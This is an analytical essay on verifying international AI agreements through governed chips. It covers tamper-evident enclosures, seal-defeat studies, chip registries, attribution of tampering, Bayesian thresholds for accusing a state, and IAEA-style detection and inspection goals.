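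In the meantime the attacker can use the chips. Gallagher describes the danger of a fait accompli, in which an attacker seizes territory so quickly that reversing the loss doesn't seem worth it to the defender. A training run could have the same effect. If inspectors came every six months, a government could unlock the example fleet just after a visit, spend three months on a training run and copy the finished model before they returned, so even perfect evidence on every chip would come too late.

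Some mechanisms deter by both denial and punishment. If an owner's attack on the example fleet had a 10% success rate and every failure destroyed a chip, the owner would lose 90,000 chips, worth $3.6 billion at $40,000 each. This loss would punish the owner without any government having to act, but it would deter the attack only if the owner had a good use for the chips while they were still locked. An authority can also punish an owner for breaking an agreement by refusing to renew its chips' licences, which denies the owner compute.

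Denial can also make punishment more credible. During the Cold War, NATO kept American soldiers near the border, but too few to stop a Soviet invasion. Snyder saw them as a tripwire because an attack would kill Americans and make it hard for the United States to stay out of the war. A tamper-evident enclosure is a much weaker tripwire because a broken seal can make an attack harder for other governments to overlook but puts far less pressure on them to respond than soldiers' deaths would.

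### Three settings

How much a chip should rely on each kind of deterrence depends on its owner. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The table shows the protection needed in each.

| Setting | The owner | Protection needed | Main form of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
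| Minimally adversarial | Has little reason to tamper | Existing security features, kept up to date | Ordinary legal penalties |
| Covertly adversarial | Tampers if it expects not to be caught | Tamper evidence and inspections | Punishment |
| Openly adversarial | Tampers even if everyone will know | Hardware that withstands physical attack or disables itself | Denial |

An American cloud company that has to report its largest training runs would usually belong in the first row, because it has customers and a licence to operate, and a court could fine it. A government that has joined an agreement and wants to keep the benefits of membership belongs in the second row. CNAS considers tamper evidence a promising and relatively feasible next step, and thinks it could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Full tamper-proofing would come later and make inspections less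 necessary.

Better evidence does little to deter a government in the third row. Suppose the penalty for the earlier attack, which leaves the attacker $8 billion ahead, is $30 billion. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that others would impose the penalty after detecting the attack, its expected loss once caught is $15 billion, so it will hold back when the chance of detection exceeds about 53%. Tamper evidence that raised the chance of detection from 10% to 80% would deter it. A more powerful government might put the chance of a response at only 10%. Its expected loss once caught is then $3 billion, and even certain detection would leave it $5 billion ahead. Such a government can act openly, and inspectors who documented the damage would tell its rivals little they did not already know.

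Tamper evidence could still expose such a government before it broke the rules openly. Its engineers would probably need to practise on some chips first, and it would want to keep the work secret during that time. If inspectors found a few hundred opened chips, other countries might have months of warning.

An owner can also move from the second row to the third without any change to its chips. If a government renounces an agreement, a firmware update cannot turn an enclosure that only records intrusion into one that disables the chip. A chip meant for a great power therefore needs some denial built in from the start, even if its owner seems likely to cooperate.

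### When denial alone would be enough

If denial worked perfectly, nobody would need a registry of who owned which chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, which covers flexHEG's international security applications, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give three reasons for keeping one. Inspectors need to find the chips they want to examine, governments need to know who controls a chip before they can retaliate for its misuse, and officials need to notice if someone is gathering ungoverned chips into a large cluster.

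An agreement could do without the registry only if every governed chip were perfectly tamper-proof and disabled itself beyond repair when attacked, the mechanism could always block a violation, and nobody had reason to worry about violations on ungoverned chips. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions might eventually hold but are very unlikely to when governments first rely seriously on flexHEG.

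Making every chip tamper-proof is harder than making each chip expensive to attack. An attacker who wants to take a powerful model out of the governed system may need to compromise only one device. If each chip in a fleet of 100,000 had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being weak, the chance of at least one weak chip would be about 63%.

Blocking every violation would require a program that could decide, from technical information available to the chip, whether any computation was dangerous. But the danger often depends on what people do with the result. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them, and the computation may look the same in both cases. The rules would also have to cover new methods that even the methods' developers do not fully understand. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which chips block the most dangerous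 kinds of training, while developers of other powerful models share verifiable test results. But a developer could withhold its results, and somebody would then have to decide whether to punish it.

Ungoverned chips are the most immediate problem. Companies have already installed millions of AI chips without such a mechanism, and a state with its own factory could secretly make more. Aarne and Petrie therefore want the registry to cover powerful ungoverned chips, data centres, factories and chipmaking equipment, with random inspections of each. They think most computing power might eventually go untracked once the system of rules enforced on the chips is mature.

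### How each approach fails

An agreement can use governed chips only to verify what their owners do, or it can have the chips enforce the rules. If the chips only verify, nothing technical stops a government from breaking the rules. The threat of retaliation is supposed to deter it, most likely because other governments would stop complying too. If the chips enforce the rules, they accept a change to those rules only when all the participating governments, or a large share of them, have signed it.

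An agreement based on verification can collapse in a day, because every side already has unrestricted computing power. Once one side leaves, all of them can start racing with methods the agreement prohibited as dangerous. Rules enforced on the chips prevent this, since a government cannot lift the restrictions on its own chips by leaving. It could build unrestricted chips instead, but that would take time and give its rivals a chance to react.

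Secret cheating does more damage under on-chip enforcement than under verification. Suppose two countries each have a fleet of 100,000 chips, and one starts cheating. If the agreement relies on verification and the other country notices after two weeks, it can respond the same day, and the cheater has gained about 3,800 chip-years of unrestricted use. If the agreement relies on on-chip enforcement, the honest country has not learned to break its own locks, because it kept the agreement. If it needs six months to do so, the cheater gains another 50,000 chip-years after it is caught.

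| Event | Agreement based on verification | Rules enforced on the chips |
|---|---|---|
| A government leaves openly | All sides can race at once | Its governed chips stay restricted |
| A government cheats secretly and others find out | They can respond immediately | They stay restricted until they can release their own chips |
| Main danger | A sudden race | One country far ahead of the rest |

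The honest governments could try to agree on an update that released their chips from the rules. If every participant had to sign it, the cheater could block it. Requiring only a majority would remove that veto, but a majority could then impose rules on a government that had done nothing wrong. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring unanimity for new rules and letting a majority extend the old ones. The cheater could then no longer shut down everyone else's chips by blocking an update, but the honest governments would still be bound by the rules that the cheater had escaped.

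Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. They make an exception for a world in which a few hours of rule-breaking could produce a decisive strategic advantage, since retaliation would come too late. They did not find this plausible in 2025. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026, which leaves less time to respond but is still far too slow to produce a decisive lead within hours.

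This conclusion depends on quick detection. If the honest country took six months to notice the cheating, verification would lose most of its advantage. Verification and licensing can also support each other. A government might claim that a fire had destroyed 5,000 chips when it had really moved them to a secret site. Under verification alone, its rivals could neither prove the deception nor safely ignore the possibility. If the chips also needed licences, the licensing authority could stop renewing them for the missing chips, which would not harm the government if it had told the truth.

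### Evidence from cyber conflict

Governments have tried both kinds of deterrence against computer intrusions, and scholars disagree about how well either works. Joseph Nye argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that punishment, denial, economic ties and norms against hitting certain targets can all discourage attacks. Richard Harknett, in a published exchange with Nye that year, objected that states are in constant contact through their networks and that deterrence is poorly suited to this environment. *Beyond deterrence* cites the exchange in explaining that punishment is difficult in cyberspace because attackers are hard to identify and states have put more into offence than defence.

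The record gives each side some support. In 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, China agreed not to hack for trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun the year before, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House later estimated at about $10 billion. The United States and its allies publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and sanctions followed. Russian hackers still disabled thousands of satellite modems in Europe when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. No state is known to have caused mass deaths through a cyberattack, which fits Nye's view, but states may have had other reasons to hold back.

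Tampering with a registered chip should be easier to punish than a computer intrusion, because the culprit should be easier to identify. An intruder can work through strangers' computers in several countries, so investigators may start with no suspect. A registered chip has a known owner and should be in a known building. If inspectors found 500 opened chip enclosures in a national data centre, its government would have to explain them. A thief or foreign saboteur could have opened them, but investigators would start with few suspects.

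Chips that destroy themselves after a failed attempt also make failure more expensive. Without this feature, an intruder can try again for almost nothing. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. On self-destructing chips, those attempts would destroy nearly $40 million of hardware. A state could easily afford this, but it might struggle to explain what happened to the chips.

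These differences disappear if the state attacks the people who control the chips. If it stole a licence-signing key over a network, there would be the same doubt about who did it as in other network intrusions, and inspectors would find every enclosure intact.

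## Evidence of tampering and proof of who did it

Physical tampering gives investigators more evidence than a stolen key does, because they can examine a damaged enclosure and show it to other governments. But the damage alone doesn't prove who or what caused it. To accuse a state, its rivals have to establish which chip was involved, who owned it and who had access to it, and then rule out accidents, theft and sabotage.

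### How the evidence works

The simplest tamper-evident device is a seal, such as a strip of brittle film or a loop of wire or optical fibre across an opening. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) explains that a seal can be easy to break as long as it is hard to repair. It also needs a serial number or a random pattern that is difficult to copy, because otherwise an intruder could replace it with a new one. Inspectors compare the seal with the record they made when they installed it.

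A conductive mesh is a net of fine wires in the walls of an enclosure. A sensor measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), and a cut or hole changes the reading. That change can trigger a tamper response or go into a record for the inspector. The sensor needs constant power, even in a warehouse. According to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022), the batteries in early enclosures shortened the devices' lives, and the meshes were more sensitive to their surroundings.

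Enclosures that generate their own secret key use a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which works without constant power. The capacitances between the wires of the mesh differ slightly from one device to the next because of variations in manufacturing. Each time the device starts, a circuit inside the enclosure measures these capacitances and calculates the key from them. If someone drilled through the wall while the power was off, the circuit would get the wrong key and the device could no longer sign messages. An inspector can test this by sending the device a random number and checking the signature on its reply. Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so a running device would also need active sensors.

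Noise, ageing, temperature and humidity alter the measurements too. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) describes error-correcting codes that cut the chance of a wrong key to one in a million or one in a billion. If every chip in the example fleet of 100,000 started once a day, the higher rate would cause about 37 false alarms a year and the lower rate about one every 27 years. But a code that corrects for these ordinary changes may also correct for the changes caused by a small hole. Maringer and Hiller calculate that a foil with 1,400 measuring points can protect its key if the intrusion ruins at least 18% of the measurements and the attacker reads the rest in digital form. If the attacker can measure the raw electrical signals, the intrusion has to ruin at least 36%.

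Inspectors also need to know what happens between visits. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any chip that stops sending it. *Towards Better Tamper and Intrusion Detection*, by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, presented a crude prototype of a comparable system, Town Crier, for cargo and stationary assets. In a data centre, ordinary faults would cause many lost signals. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, the example fleet would have about 54 stops a day. Even if only one stop in ten caused a lost signal, inspectors would have nearly 2,000 a year to explain.

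Power logs could explain some signs of tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that chips record when they are switched on and off, and that owners explain any period when a chip was off. An owner who secretly took a chip to a laboratory for ten hours would then have to fake a repair order or power cut covering those hours.

Cameras can show who handled the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that international inspectors install their own cameras and point them at the chips, and that the parties jointly monitor the entrances used to move chips in and out. It rates entrance monitoring as highly feasible within two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. The operator will want assurance that the images do not reveal what the cluster is computing.

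| Part | What an inspector checks | Innocent causes of an alarm | Effect of cooling and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Whether it is intact and matches its record | Knocks, wear, an inspector's mistake | Technicians must break and replace it |
| Conductive mesh | Whether the keys survive and the log is clean | Temperature changes, a flat battery | Pipes and vents need gaps in the mesh |
| PUF enclosure | Whether the chip can still sign | Noise, ageing, humidity | Heat shifts the readings, and a new enclosure means a new key |
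| "All OK" signal | Whether every chip reports on time | Network faults, power cuts | Repairs interrupt it |
| Power log | Whether the owner can explain each gap | Power cuts, idle machines | Each repair adds a gap |
| Camera | Who touched which chip | Routine maintenance | Racks and pipes block the view |

Cooling is the hardest of these problems for an enclosure around an AI chip. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while one that surrounds both has to let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metallised foam that blocks any straight path inside, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. A liquid-cooled enclosure could keep its own coolant in a closed loop and pass the heat to a second loop outside. Nobody has shown that these arrangements can run for years without false alarms beside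 a chip whose temperature rises and falls with its workload.

### The Los Alamos seal studies

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent 15 years trying to defeat seals, which meant opening a seal and then closing or replacing it without the inspector noticing. In an early study, defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports 289 attacks on a further range of seals, from cheap plastic to expensive electronics, in which every seal was defeated.

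By 2006 the team had studied 244 seal designs in detail and developed 393 attacks. Nuclear inspectors somewhere in the world were using 46 of them. The team defeated all 244 designs, with one practised person working alone with only low-tech methods. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, gives these figures for the fastest attack on each seal.

| Measure | Mean | Median |
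|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better. Each extra dollar on the price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack.

Some of these defeats are less certain than others. Only 14% of the attacks fooled real users or inspectors who examined the seals, and half of those tests were informal. For another 52%, a demonstration or briefing persuaded users that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team had no users to ask and relied on its own judgement. That could overstate the success rate. On the other hand, Johnston and Garcia point out in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that security managers often send their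 best inspectors to such tests, where they are unusually alert. At one conference, 72 specialists in tamper detection tried to pick out food and medicine packages that an undergraduate had opened and closed again, and did no better than chance.

The findings are a stronger argument against careless inspection than against seals. Johnston estimates that about 60% of the attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes in how people fit and check the seals. For example, inspectors could carry a genuine seal for comparison, which they rarely do. But Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never adopt such changes.

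Johnston also points out that an ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a fresh seal. Johnston's team therefore built prototypes that hold a secret number and erase it when someone opens the container. An intruder has one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing a four-byte number. Inspectors have to report the number to headquarters, which also proves they made the visit. A PUF enclosure relies on the same principle, because an intruder cannot restore the key that the damage destroyed.

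Petrie and Aarne accept that some older seals are breakable but argue that tampering with a large share of a data centre's chips would still be hard to hide. Johnston's average figures for the time and materials needed to defeat a seal do not support this argument. At those averages, resealing 100,000 enclosures would take about 2,300 hours, little more than one person's working year, and $62,000 in materials.

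Repetition helps the inspectors if each attempt has some chance of going wrong. Suppose 1% of attempts leave a visible mark. Someone who opened ten enclosures would have about a 90% chance of leaving no marks, but someone who opened 10,000 would mark about 100 of them. Whether inspectors found those would depend on how many chips they checked and how often. If the method never leaves a mark they can recognise, repetition doesn't help them. For about 15% of the 289 attacks, Johnston and Garcia could identify no technology that would reveal the attack.

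Other safeguards support Petrie and Aarne's reply better than the seals do. The attackers would still have to unlock each chip after opening its enclosure, and they could not take thousands of chips out of their racks without appearing on cameras and leaving gaps in power logs and "all OK" signals. Los Alamos tested seals mostly in isolation, without these safeguards. The reply is therefore persuasive for a covert attempt to unlock a whole fleet, as long as the inspectors control the cameras. It offers little reassurance where a few chips are enough, as they may be for stealing a model or practising an attack.

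### From a damaged chip to a charge

Suppose inspectors find 40 damaged enclosures in the data centre that houses the example fleet. They have to identify the chips before they can draw any conclusions about the owner. A working chip can identify itself by signing a message with its private key, but a chip that has erased its keys cannot, so inspectors also need permanent markings on the chip and the enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes pairing components so that none works with a substitute, which would make it harder to put an undamaged enclosure around an altered chip.

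Forty damaged enclosures may not be unusual. If wear and accidents damage one enclosure in 1,000 each year, inspectors should expect about 50 in a fleet of this size every six months. The pattern of damage is more revealing than the total. If all 40 were in one rack, the cause could be a leaking pipe or a team of engineers tampering with them, and a laboratory could look for corrosion from a leak or tool marks from tampering. Investigators would also check whether anyone had altered the silicon, since a fault that breaks the mesh will not also rewire the chip.

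The inspectors then have to find out who could have reached the chips. Door records and repair orders help, but the owner keeps them, and a state that had cheated could change them. Footage from the inspectors' own cameras is better evidence. If the footage has a gap, it may matter when the gap occurred and who controlled the power supply.

Foreign intelligence may supply the missing proof, such as an intercepted order to open the chips. But publishing it could expose the informant or reveal to the target which of its phones is insecure. Governments can avoid this by using secret information only to choose where inspectors look, and basing their public case on what the inspectors find. *International Security Applications* cites Israel's 2007 operation against a suspected Syrian reactor as an example of intelligence supporting nuclear controls. That case also shows how delay can hinder inspectors.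 Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and the United States released photographs of it in April 2008. By the time inspectors visited that June, Syria had cleared the site. The inspectors did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

A damaged chip is easier to share than an intercepted phone call, because laboratories in several countries can examine it. Full disclosure is also risky here, because a detailed account of how someone got through the enclosure could help other states do the same. Investigators might therefore show that account only to a small group of technical experts from both sides and neutral countries.

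### What a registry adds

Investigators can trace a damaged chip to a government only if a registry links the chip to an owner and a location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, seven included on-site inspectors, and five included tamper-proof cameras.

*International Security Applications* expects a registry to begin with a census based on chipmakers' records. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, which come from Epoch AI, suggest how much those records would cover. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had traced only about 3 million chips, 15% of the total, to particular buildings, although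 it searched only large sites. The example fleet is half a percent of the total, so the first version of a registry could easily miss a fleet of that size.

The registry also has to track each chip until it is destroyed. If 2% of the example fleet failed each year, the owner would write off 2,000 chips a year. An owner who falsely included 100 working chips among them each year would have 300 unrecorded chips after three years. The owner could practice tampering on these or use them to run a stolen model. Petrie and Aarne expect cheats to physically tamper with only as many chips as they could plausibly report as "lost".

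*International Security Applications* proposes sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. An agreement could require the operator to hand in each dead chip before receiving a replacement, and the facility could check the chip's identity and look for signs of tampering. Lost chips are harder to handle because the owner has nothing to hand in. The agreement could set a small allowance for losses and treat anything above it as a violation, whatever the explanation. This would punish some honest owners after a real theft or fire, but without a limit, reporting chips as lost would be the easiest way to take them out of the system.

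American law may soon require some of this reporting. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would require export licence holders to report tampering, including failed attempts. But an exporter may be far from the chip and would prefer not to accuse a customer. The duty would also cover only exported chips, whereas a registry for an agreement between rivals would have to include the chips each kept at home.

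### When the owner may not be responsible

A rented chip involves at least two parties. The cloud company can touch the hardware, while the tenant, perhaps in another country, can only send it work. Damage to the enclosure therefore points to the cloud company or its staff. If the tenant exploited a software flaw to run a prohibited computation, the enclosure would be intact, and investigators would need records of who was using the chip at the time. American lawmakers have begun to distinguish the two cases. A June amendment, Huizenga (2026), would have officials look for ways to verify whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Moolenaar, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another place, when officials see a serious security risk. Both approaches still depend on the cloud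 company knowing who its customer is, which is difficult if the customer uses a shell company.

After a resale, the seller can say that the enclosure was intact when the chip left, and the buyer can say that it arrived damaged. A joint inspection at the handover would settle many such disputes, with the seller responsible until the buyer signed for the chip. A seal that records the time of a break-in would help with the rest. One of the Los Alamos prototypes, the Time Trap, displays the time someone opened the container and a code that an intruder cannot predict for any later time. Its parts cost less than $8. If it showed an opening on 3 May and the chip changed hands on 10 May, suspicion would fall on the seller or the seller's staff.

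Governments and companies will sometimes blame rogue employees. Petrie and Aarne mention Volkswagen, where dozens of staff helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. In 2015 the head of its American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, and prosecutors later charged its former chief executive. The number of chips opened helps show whether managers knew. Two technicians might open five chips on a night shift without their managers' knowledge, but it is hard to believe that they could open 5,000.

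Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for its officials' actions even if they disobeyed orders. It is responsible for private individuals' actions mainly when it instructed, directed or controlled them. A government could therefore leave the tampering to a nominally private company, and its rivals would then have to prove the connection. An agreement could close this gap by making each government responsible for every registered chip on its territory.

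Finally, someone may damage the chips to incriminate their owner. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that seemed to point to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Framing a chip owner would take less skill, since the saboteur only has to break enclosures and leave them for inspectors to find. A real cheat would try to hide the damage and would want the computing power, so if investigators found broken seals but no sign of altered silicon, unexplained electricity use or prohibited computation, sabotage would be a serious possibility. However, a government caught early in a real attack could also claim sabotage, because it might not have unlocked any chips yet. Cameras under the inspectors' control would protect an innocent owner against framing, which gives honest governments a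 reason to accept them.

### False alarms and false accusations

Inspectors can miss tampering or report tampering that did not happen, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Johnston and Garcia say that the two errors are about equally undesirable in most applications, and that inspectors know a false accusation can have serious consequences. People who don't face those consequences may be too suspicious. When the Los Alamos team asked volunteers to find forged clay seals, the volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time and called too many genuine seals fake, even though the team had told them that forgeries were rare.

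Suppose a neutral government thinks there is a 1% chance that the owner of the example fleet is cheating. An inspection has a 90% chance of raising an alarm if the owner is cheating and a 5% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cheating after an alarm is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

The alarm makes it 15 times as likely that the owner cheated, but an innocent explanation is still much more probable because honest owners are so much more common. Raising the inspection's detection rate from 90% to 99% would increase the probability that an alarm indicates cheating to only 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would increase it to 90%.

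How sure a neutral government needs to be before it accuses an owner of cheating depends on how much damage each mistake would do. Suppose a false accusation would do $30 billion of damage, perhaps by breaking up the agreement, and ignoring a real violation would do $10 billion. The government should then accuse the owner only if the probability of cheating is above 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. Below that, it should keep investigating.

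Suppose the government then finds unexplained gaps in the power logs, which it would expect in 60% of cases of cheating and 2% of innocent ones. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the odds of cheating rise 30-fold and the probability reaches about 85%, which is enough to accuse. But a single accident could both damage enclosures and interrupt the power. The gaps would then add much less evidence, and the government could make a grave mistake by counting the same event twice.

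An accuser that is wrong also loses credibility. In 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The informant behind the claim later admitted that he had lied. When American officials warned in early 2022 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, sceptics brought up Iraq. A state that wanted to cheat could exploit wariness of false accusations by setting off false alarms until inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously.

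Governments may also disagree about the same evidence because they began with different suspicions. A rival that had put the chance of cheating at 20% before the first alarm would put it at about 82% afterward, and would already be ready to accuse the owner. The neutral government would still put the chance at 15% and would see the accusation as reckless, so the rival might have to impose any penalty without its help.

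## Detection goals from nuclear safeguards applied to AI chips

Governments could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand how much tampering inspectors should be able to find, how quickly and with what probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has used such figures since the 1970s. Its model for agreements with member states, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), also known as INFCIRC/153, aims for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Inspectors do not guard the material, so a government can always take it. The hope is that it won't try if it expects inspectors to notice before it has a bomb.

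### How the IAEA sets its goals

The 1972 document did not put numbers on "timely" or "significant". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, explains that an advisory group of experts proposed numerical values in 1977. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacturing. IAEA (2022), the current edition of the agency's safeguards glossary, also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, which it calls the conversion time. A timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. The goals below come from an earlier edition that Cochran quotes.

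| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has every factory it needs, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Inspectors also choose a detection probability, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%, which determines how many items they check. The IAEA glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and says only that better detection is expected to deter more.

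Cochran thinks the figures are too lax. He accepts the estimate of 7–10 days for turning metal into weapon parts, because in 1945 Los Alamos needed nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. But with a detection goal of one month, a state could finish the parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect anything. Even if inspectors met the goal, there would be too little time for the agency to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work, so a useful goal has to allow time for the response as well as for detection. He also cites an earlier argument that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller.

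### A significant quantity of chips

No treaty sets such figures for AI chips, so the ones here are illustrative. Training a model that takes C operations within t seconds requires

Q = C/(r·t) chips,

where r is the number of operations each chip performs a second. An H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. If a competitive model takes 10²⁶ operations, training it requires about 7,900 chip-years. The example fleet of 100,000 governed chips would finish in 29 days, and 10,000 of them would take about 290 days. If a model would be out of date after much longer than that, 10,000 chips is a reasonable significant quantity for training.

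Other violations need far fewer chips, and Aarne and Petrie point out that extracting a finished model may take only one. An agreement would therefore need separate detection goals for training and model theft, much as the IAEA has separate goals for plutonium and low-enriched uranium.

The significant quantity for training would also need regular revision. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for algorithms to improve rapidly, so that a given amount of compute can do much more. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, the significant quantity would fall from 10,000 chips to about 1,100 in two years. Ansari points out that a developer can also save compute by distillation, training a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one.

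Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. They think an agreement can succeed by governing the most advanced models of the day, with governments renegotiating the thresholds as the technology changes. That is persuasive if the danger is a lead over rivals, but less so if it is a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, because the number of chips needed for that ability keeps falling however far the most advanced models have progressed.

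### From tampering to a finished model

The chip equivalent of conversion time is the time from the first tampering to a usable model. This section follows the IAEA's pessimism by assuming that the state has already found a flaw, practised on spare chips and prepared its data and code. The laboratory case again assumes ten hours per chip and 200 workstations, each running 7,000 hours a year.

| Attack | Chips altered | Time to unlock them | Time to train or copy the model | Total |
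|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training after a software break | 100,000 | 1 day | 29 days | 30 days |
| Training after laboratory work | 10,000 | 26 days | 290 days | About 10 months |
| Extracting a finished model | 1 | 10 hours | A few hours | Under a day |

If T is this total, a is the time needed to analyse an inspection and R is the time governments need to respond, the longest safe interval between inspections is

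I = T − a − R.

If analysis takes a week and a response takes two, inspectors would have to visit every nine days to stop the 30-day attack. A visit about every nine months would be enough to stop the laboratory attack. Model theft takes less than the three weeks needed for analysis and response, so no schedule of visits would be frequent enough to stop it.

With a fixed timetable, the owner knows when to start and stop a training run to avoid a visit. If visits came at random, once every 30 days on average, a 30-day training run would have about a 63% chance of at least one visit. Raising that chance to 90% would take a visit every 13 days on average.

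Surprise also depends on how much warning the owner gets. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice elsewhere, though it may make some visits without notice. An owner with a day's notice could not repair 10,000 opened enclosures but could easily reinstall the approved firmware.

### How many chips to inspect

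Suppose an owner has tampered with a share f of the chips, and an inspection of an altered chip spots the tampering with probability d. One inspection of a randomly chosen chip finds tampering with probability f·d and misses it with probability 1 − f·d. If s inspections are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − f·d)^s.

The table applies this to the example fleet at the IAEA's three common detection probabilities, assuming that inspectors always recognise an altered chip (d = 1).

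| Chips altered | Inspections for 20% | Inspections for 50% | Inspections for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 69 | 230 |
| 100 | About 220 | About 690 | About 2,300 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |

The last row needs a different formula, because the one above allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice. With repeats, they would need about 230,000 inspections to have a 90% chance of finding one altered chip, more than twice the number of chips in the fleet. The IAEA's formula avoids this:

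n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For one altered chip in 100,000 and β = 0.1, n is 90,000. For 100 altered chips, this formula gives almost the same answer as the simpler one.

More inspections are needed if each one can miss an altered chip. If an inspection detects an altered chip only half the time (d = 0.5), finding at least one of 100 altered chips with 90% probability takes about 4,600 inspections instead of 2,300. If only one chip is altered, even checking the whole fleet once would give only a 50% chance of finding it.

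The IAEA counts an inspector's year as 300 days of up to eight hours, or at most 2,400 hours. If each chip took an hour to inspect, a round of 2,300 inspections would take one inspector almost a year, and a round of 90,000 would take about 38 inspector-years. The agency saves effort by combining many quick checks with a few precise ones, and a chip inspectorate could do the same. It might have all 100,000 chips sign a random number to expose any that are missing, check the enclosures of 2,300 for signs of opening, and send 22 to a laboratory to look for altered circuits.

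For training, the number of inspections needed in a year does not depend on how many chips the state alters. A small group of altered chips is harder to find, but it has to run for longer. Suppose inspectors choose chips at random times, and inspect each chip λ times a year on average. If the training run uses A chip-years, the chance of detecting it before it ends is

1 − e^(−d·λ·A).

The chance of detection reaches 90% when d·λ·A is about 2.3. With A at 7,900 chip-years and d = 1, λ is about 0.0003, or 29 inspections a year for the whole fleet. If only one inspection in ten recognised the tampering, 290 would be enough. Inspectors would need twice as many inspections to have the same chance of detecting the run by its halfway point. They would also need more if the state did part of the training on chips they did not know about.

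Extracting a model in ten hours uses about a thousandth of a chip-year. By the same formula, inspectors would have to examine every chip more than five times a day for a 90% chance of catching the theft in progress. Random inspection can therefore detect a large secret training run with relatively few inspections, but it is almost useless for stopping the theft of a model.

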